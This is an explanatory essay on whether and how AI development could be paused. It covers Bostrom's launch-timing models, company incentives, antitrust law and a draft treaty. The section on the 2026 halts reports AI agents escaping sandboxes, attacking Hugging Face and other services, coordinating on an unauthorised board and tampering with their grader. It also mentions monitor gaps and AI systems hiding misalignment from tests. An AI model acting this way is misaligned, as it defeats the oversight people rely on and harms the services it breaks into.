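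Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it is unwarranted. One reason for doubt is that the work AI cannot do would limit total output. If AI did 80% of all work instantly and at no cost, while people did the other 20% at their present speed, output per person could rise at most fivefold. Over 20 years, that would be growth of a little over 8% a year, which is extraordinary but far below 30%. Output could rise further only if AI also took over the remaining work.

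Physical limits would also slow the economic gains. Power stations take years to build, and a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Governments may restrict automation, and people may prefer a human teacher or judge even when an AI is cheaper.

AI would also have to become good enough to replace people across most jobs. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate even AI research. That month the institute also suggested that the data centres being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them. If both claims are right, the number of agents may soon matter less than what they can do without help.

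If explosive growth is realistic, both a pause and a single project's restrictions would mean more lost output. If a government kept AGI off the market for a year, the economy would lose about as much output as if an agreement had delayed AGI's development by a year.

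## How long a delay is worth its cost?

A delay could mean more deaths as well as lost output. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. A superintelligence that did what its makers intended might prevent many of those deaths, but one that did not might kill everyone. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these possibilities and asks which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life. He uses "launch" to mean putting superintelligence to work at full scale, which may happen some time after a developer has built it.

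Philosophers call this way of counting person-affecting because it includes only people who already exist. An impersonal view also includes everyone who might be born later. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work, so his results alone are not enough to decide whether the world should pause.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest case, the only choice is between launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

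(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon.

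### When waiting pays

Suppose safety research steadily reduces the risk of a failed launch. Let p be that risk today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, so life expectancy is 1/m0 before and 1/m1 after.

Waiting a little longer has two benefits. The risk of failure falls by rp a year, and each unit of risk avoided is worth 1/m1 years of life. People also live through the waiting time itself. The cost is that a fraction m0 of them die each year and miss a launch that would have been worth (1 − p)/m1 years to them. Waiting therefore pays as long as

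rp/m1 + 1 > m0(1 − p)/m1, which simplifies to p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the best launch time depends on r. If r is 10% a year, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to 19%, which takes about 9.5 years. If r is 50%, it is best to wait until the risk is below 5%, which takes about 4.8 years. If r is 2%, the cut-off is 54%, which is above the starting risk, so it is best to launch immediately.

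Bostrom's appendix contains the same condition, solved for the waiting time. His table gives 9.4 years and 3.9 years for the first two cases because he counts the fall over a whole year. A risk that halves every year is falling at a continuous rate of 69%, not 50%. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
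| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Worthwhile delays are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They also tend to be short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are long when research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is very high.

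The figure of 1,400 years matters less here than in the simple case. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the wait would shrink only from 9.4 years to 9.1 if a successful launch made people immortal. It would grow to about 19.5 years if success merely raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60. The timing results therefore depend on a large gain in lifespan, but the gain need not be as large as 1,400 years.

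The best launch date can still be very dangerous. In the 9.4-year case, the risk at launch is 19%. Under the formula, that date is best because with any further delay, people now alive would lose more from ordinary deaths than they would gain from more safety work.

### Patience, risk and age

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the 97% limit in the simple case drops to 44%.

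Discounting matters most when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best wait from zero to 29 years. If the risk halves every year instead, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

Two other adjustments change the best wait in opposite directions. With the 3% discount and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years. But people dislike gambling with their lives, and few would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. When Bostrom adds a typical degree of this caution, the wait rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is 21%.

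Better medicine would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for superintelligence. If people became confident that the death rate would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they could expect about as many deaths during a 50-year wait as they would now expect in less than ten years. Narrow medical AI could produce such a breakthrough, so a pause that let medical research continue could prevent some of the deaths that would otherwise occur during it. Bostrom doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

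The best date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60 years, and about four months for someone who expects to live another ten. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a government that prioritizes the worst-off should launch sooner than one that weighs everyone equally.

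Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The best launch date would then be much later, because the young would lose a great deal if the launch failed and the old would gain little if it succeeded. He rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loss, which a successful launch might remove.

### Why a late pause may achieve more

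Safety research probably advances unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once a developer has a finished system, researchers can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

He divides the time after AGI becomes available into four stages. In one version, a risk of 50% would fall like this:

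| Stage | Length | Yearly rate of fall | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

The best pause in this case lasts about 16 months, until the end of the fast stage. It would last 3.6 months if the risk started at 5%, and 6.3 years if it started at 80%. These results account for the 3% discount, better life after launch and the dislike of gambling.

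A 16-month pause at this point cuts the risk almost in half. If research before AGI reduces the risk by 5% a year, an earlier delay would have to last more than 12 years to achieve the same cut, which is the argument for saving a pause until late.

Bostrom also considers letting the decision-maker speed up development. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and research in the meantime lowers that risk by 5% a year. If nobody can change AGI's arrival date, the best plan is to wait for it and then pause for 11 months, which brings the risk down to about 10%. If development could speed up without limit, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and launch it 16 months later, at a risk of 26%. People now alive would get the benefits almost 20 years earlier, but the risk would be 16 percentage points higher.

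Speeding up is not always best. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80%, the best plan uses all five years and then adds a pause of a little over two years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then slow down before fully deploying it.

He chose the 70% and 5% rates of progress himself. Researchers plausibly learn faster from the real system than from its predecessors, but nobody knows whether they would learn 14 times faster, as those rates imply. If the burst of progress were small, most of the case for hurrying towards AGI would disappear.

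The case for a late pause also depends on a finished system being safe to keep and study, but the Hugging Face breach began during an internal test. If an AGI could do serious damage from inside the laboratory, some of the danger would come before launch, and Bostrom's figures would understate the value of an earlier pause.

Competition also makes a late pause difficult. Bostrom thinks the length of such a pause may be easier to choose than the date when AGI arrives, because company leaders and policymakers will be paying closer attention by then. But a developer will also have the most to gain from launching first at that point. He estimates that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead. On his figures, a lead of three or four months would cover only the very fast stage, which removes about 30% of the risk. The rest of a 16-month pause would require either a larger lead or an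 agreement with rivals, and governments would have to prepare for such an agreement before the system was finished.

### Letting tests set the date

A fixed pause is a crude tool when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another model, Bostrom assumes that the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test. For example, a system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails its test 30% of the time. After each result, the developer updates its estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep working.

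Tests of this kind can expose a terrible system but are less useful for distinguishing a fairly safe one from a moderately dangerous one. If the risk stayed constant from test to test, a system with an 80% risk would pass five tests in a row about 0.03% of the time, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and 59% for one with a 10% risk.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it raises the average delay from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, where safety research stays productive for longer, it cuts the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the risk from 15% to 17%. The developer is better off in both because it can launch sooner when the results are good and hold back when they are bad.

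The value of delaying to run tests depends on whether the tests are reliable and whether anyone acts on the results. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns in another context that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its abilities. A dangerous system could then pass as often as a safe one, and each pass would give the developer false confidence. Bostrom himself stresses that test results are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to delay because of them.

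### How a pause can do harm

In his timing models, Bostrom assumes that someone can simply choose the launch date. Real pauses are harder to arrange, and he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners warn of a disaster that does not happen, they lose credibility. While development is paused, the world also remains exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other threats that a better system might have helped to reduce.

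A pause could move AI development to less careful developers or less cooperative states. If it exempted national security, the work could move into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. Research on chips and algorithms might also continue, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends.

A pause could also last too long. The people who control the launch may be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same. Bostrom thinks rivalry would probably keep competing developers from postponing forever. He worries more about a single dominant project or an international body that can set the date as it likes.

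The list gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that pausing would do more harm than good. Some of the dangers also exclude one another. For example, a pause that collapses because its members cheat will not become permanent. And the dangers depend on the kind of pause:

| Kind of pause | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead on precautions | Needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up | Too short if the race is close |
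| One government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions and abuse of power |
| States agree on a worldwide ban | Can cover military projects too | Could become permanent or require oppressive enforcement |

Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leader relatively attractive. If the United States and China were equally close to building dangerous systems, he suggests they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. This coordinated pause would be far more limited than an indefinite global ban.

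### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom notes that the 97% risk can also be read as the share of humanity that would die. A launch that was certain to kill 97 out of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would yield an average of 42 years per person, compared with 40 without it. It would therefore count as worthwhile under the formula, though almost everyone would regard it as mass murder. Yet a 97% chance that everyone dies gives each person the same odds, and it is arguably worse, because if it goes wrong there are no survivors to carry on.

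A defender could reply that killing people deliberately is different from allowing a risky technology, and that a risk shared by all is fairer than a plan that saves a few. Bostrom's later models are also more cautious than the simple one, but the same comparison applies to them. A 21% risk at launch, as in the 8.4-year case, corresponds to the certain death of about 1.7 billion people. Bostrom does not present any of these figures as a policy, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

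Future generations are the largest omission. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our region of the universe could lose more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. On this view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. A 20-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by two millionths of a percentage point.

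The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because they mainly consider different people's interests. The 2003 paper already says that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people must survive long enough to benefit.

Even the impersonal view does not support waiting for ever, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) that balances this background danger against the risk of launching. We can adapt the formula above to show the effect if we replace the death rate m0 with h, the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation, and assume that a successful launch removes that danger. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as p is greater than h/(h + r).

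With a starting risk of 50%, and with h set at 0.1% purely for illustration, the two views compare as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, counting only people now alive | Best wait for humanity's long-term survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 years | About 38 years |
| 1% | No wait | About 170 years |

If h were 1%, the 38 years would fall to about 17. The two views differ most when safety research is slow. Someone who counts only existing people then sees little reason to wait, because most of them would die before the risk fell much, while someone who cares about humanity's survival sees a reason to wait for generations.

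Besides long and good lives for themselves, many existing people want their children to live well and humanity to continue. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours delay while concern for elderly parents favours speed, and that the two may roughly cancel out. His answer does not address the wish for humanity to outlive everyone now alive. He told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall, but thought it worth studying as part of a more complete view.

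Haggstrom finds this defence inadequate, because policymakers may use the conclusion and ignore the restriction. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He expects, though this is a guess rather than a survey result, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. Consent would also be hard to require evenly, since people who die during a delay may not have agreed to it either. Still, launching could kill people who would have chosen to wait, and a calculation of average lifespan doesn't include their choice.

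Bostrom's models also concentrate the danger in a single moment. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which Bostrom summarises, treats it as a danger that continues for as long as the AI runs. A planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. At 1% a year, the total risk would reach about 10% after ten years and 33% after 40. In Jones's model, the best stopping time depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, they should stop early. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, they should accept a much higher total risk, because longer lives do not lose their value as quickly as extra income does. A pause therefore seems to sacrifice much less if AI mainly makes rich people richer than if it keeps people alive.

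All these answers depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. That rate also depends partly on how a pause is run, because a pause could put more researchers and compute into safety work or deprive researchers of the newer models they need to study. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the best wait is 8.8 years and the risk at launch is 32%. If better-funded research doubles the rate to 10%, the best wait is only slightly longer, at 9.4 years, but the risk at launch is 19%.

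## Will companies slow down without being made to?

A company that delays its own models pays for the delay itself, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the extra safety. Take five companies that are each considering a six-month pause. Each pause lowers the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. The disaster would cost the world $5 trillion, including $100 billion for each company, which is all that the company is worth. One pause is therefore worth $100 billion to the world but only $2 billion to the company that makes it. If a company would lose $10 billion by pausing alone and $4 billion by pausing along with the others, its choices look like this:

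| | The four rivals carry on | The four rivals pause |
|---|---|---|
| The company carries on | $0 | Gains $8 billion |
| The company pauses | Loses $8 billion | Gains $6 billion |

The company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all five would do better if they all paused than if none did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI developers.

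The figures are invented, and with other figures a company would pause alone. A company with a comfortable lead, for example, might lose only $1 billion in sales by pausing, less than the $2 billion it gains in safety. A company also gains more from a pause if the danger is to its own systems, or if customers would leave after an accident. Legal liability also increases the gain from pausing when the company can afford to compensate the victims. It does less to prevent the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. In the example, the company would already lose everything in the disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would not change its decision.

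### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), reasoning that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

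This argument holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that carry on. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each developer may believe this about itself and so conclude that it should keep going. The Future of Life Institute's grades give Anthropic's version limited support. Anthropic scored only slightly higher than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its pause would not have left only reckless companies developing advanced AI.

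The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have such a model can make that argument about theirs, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, which is among the most dangerous situations in the race models.

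The threshold is also high. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had roughly doubled the pace of progress. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this does not oblige the company to pause.

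*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped the pledge but notes that it did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. The company also added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models, so outsiders can learn more about the danger than before, though they can no longer cite a promise to stop.

### The halts of 2026

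In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. They also broke into four other services, Fortune (2026) reports.

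OpenAI had already seen two warning signs. Earlier in the year it had withdrawn a model from internal use, then restored limited use under new controls. OpenAI wrote that this model, unlike older ones, often looked for ways around the limits of a sandbox instead of stopping when it reached them. According to IT Brief UK, the model once issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out.

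The second warning came by 4 July, when the agents in the hacking test caused an outage in OpenAI's software repository. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, staff blocked one method of attack, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the repository and resumed the tests. These repairs fixed the outage but left the agents able to escape again, and the attack on Hugging Face followed about a week later.

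OpenAI then stopped much more of its work. Some of this was reinforcement learning (RL), training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The company had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability its safety framework calls "Critical". The August figures below come mostly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

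| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Varied; many Astra runs were still waiting on 18 August | Each run had to meet new security rules |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | The attack and the signs about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
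| The largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| RL training and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error in September | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs and no internet access |

OpenAI gave the restart date of the largest run in a later post, *Path to Astra*. During the August halts, the company continued smaller training runs and product work.

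Anthropic paused some of its work for a similar reason. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured security tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The models were far from able to replace its research staff, so neither of the policy's two commitments seems to have required the halt.

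OpenAI itself decided when to end its September pause. It first had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

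OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that had paused because OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, could have stayed idle for those three weeks while OpenAI trained. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, long delays of this kind can keep both firms racing.

No public evidence shows that a rival gained from any of these halts. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew strongly in the third quarter despite the August halts, and OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat over the next two months, but nothing links this to its September pause. Both companies were holding back some work that summer, so neither had a clear chance to overtake the other. A loss could still appear if the delayed research leads to a later or weaker model.

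OpenAI says the halts caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It halted and added the monitoring without waiting for rivals to do the same, which is good evidence that a developer will stop when its own systems are out of control. But its two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, and each ended once the company judged its own environment secure enough. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for a year to study a danger that mostly threatens other people.

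### The letter and the essay

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused, according to Felstead. The next prominent appeal came on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

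The statement asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that becomes necessary, so people could sign it without wanting a slowdown now. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Several signatories could have slowed their own companies' work but appealed to the government instead, as one would expect of people who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

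*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for an immediate slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. Since then, AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack has shown what a group of misaligned agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, though Amodei wants slower progress rather than a halt in training.

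His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, before trying to include authoritarian states. The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a company has little reason to slow down unless it can trust reports that its rivals have slowed down too.

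Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also pledged to match the commitment to admit evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Two companies have promised to admit evaluators, who would make a slowdown easier to check but would not cause one.

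In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic made its proposal while it was leading and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slowed down equally, the leader would probably keep its lead for longer. This benefit makes Anthropic more likely to stick to such an agreement, but it also gives companies further behind a reason to refuse one.

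The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. This doesn't show that either evaluator would hide a breach. But a company that doubts its rival's evaluators will also doubt their report that the rival has slowed down, so evaluators the companies did not choose would be more useful.

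### Why competition law stands in the way

Companies that want to slow down together may break the law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering justifications. A joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

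The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that when a model shows dangerous capabilities in a test, its developer and the developers of similar models should all stop until they have dealt with the danger. They describe four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests these legal risks:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
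| Developers agree with one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pause | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| A law requires developers to pause | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The voluntary pause with the least legal risk is also the least likely to work, because of the prisoner's dilemma. Inspections, penalties for cheating and a duty to notify rivals would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

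Safety may be a poor defence if companies are sued under antitrust law for agreeing to pause. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI developers could reply that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more lenient if the pause was monitored and dangerous test results had triggered it. A company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials had decided not to. Felstead says the fear of such cases may already discourage milder cooperation, such as joint safety tests and shared information.

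Existing antitrust exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei has therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also supports giving developers a way to hold safety talks.

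Their suspicion has an economic basis. A joint slowdown would save each developer money, which would help a pause hold but is also what a cartel would want. A narrow antitrust waiver could let companies agree on tests and limits on training while keeping any agreement on prices or customers illegal. Government officials could also attend the talks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can do part of this without Congress by publishing guidance on when they would judge a safety agreement by the rule of reason. Lawfare published this proposal in March, and the two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation among competitors. Guidance would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

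### The White House accord

The companies' one joint commitment with the government does not limit the pace of development. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

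The outside auditors are to check the companies, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure, but would not face a fine or court order under the accord itself. Officials and the companies took until 3 December to agree dates for its first steps.

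## Could governments make a pause hold?

Unlike companies, governments can ban a kind of training for every developer on their territory, inspect data centres and punish violators. But a national law leaves foreign developers free to carry on, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement between great powers. A pause among governments therefore lasts only while each prefers it to racing.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a full treaty of 15 articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team believed the plan would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time, but conceded that the political will did not exist.

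### What the draft would require

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The main limits apply to the compute that goes into training:

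| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| A new model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Anything below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The ban would cover some training runs smaller than those used for the leading models of 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but allows work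 on applications such as medical diagnosis.

This pause begins when the agreement comes into force and doesn't need an accident or test result to trigger it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a later pause called Plan A (summarised in Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Bostrom's argument for a late pause supports a plan of this kind.

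Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can tell in advance when a dangerous ability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to control what people do with it, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up AI research. Amodei now believes AI has begun to do so. If he is right, a pause agreed today would already need the more intrusive inspections that control how people use existing models.

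To check compliance, states would register every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to register anything. States would have 120 days to list the location and type of these chips and move them into declared facilities, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work would help show whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Where inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

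Under the draft, a state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It could then be inspected at 24 hours' notice, sanctioned or made to surrender chips. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on the offending facilities.

These provisions are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the two countries, must approve each of these inspections and rule on violations by consensus. As the draft stands, either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil or a ruling that it had cheated. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on threats to act alone.

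The agreement has no end date. Conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the world to be ready for one that lasts decades. A state could leave with 12 months' notice if it first gave up its large chip clusters or made them permanently unusable. A small country might have to accept that condition, but the United States or China would more likely leave and keep its chips.

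### When a state would comply

Let p be the chance that other states catch a cheat in time to stop it, L what the cheat loses if they do, and G what it gains from undetected progress. Cheating has an expected cost of pL and an expected gain of (1 − p)G, so a state complies if

pL > (1 − p)G, which simplifies to p > G/(G + L).

If the gain equals the loss, a detection rate just above 50% is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, the rate must exceed about 91%, and if it is a hundred times the loss, about 99%. A state that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may value the gain very highly, and ordinary sanctions would then hardly affect its decision.

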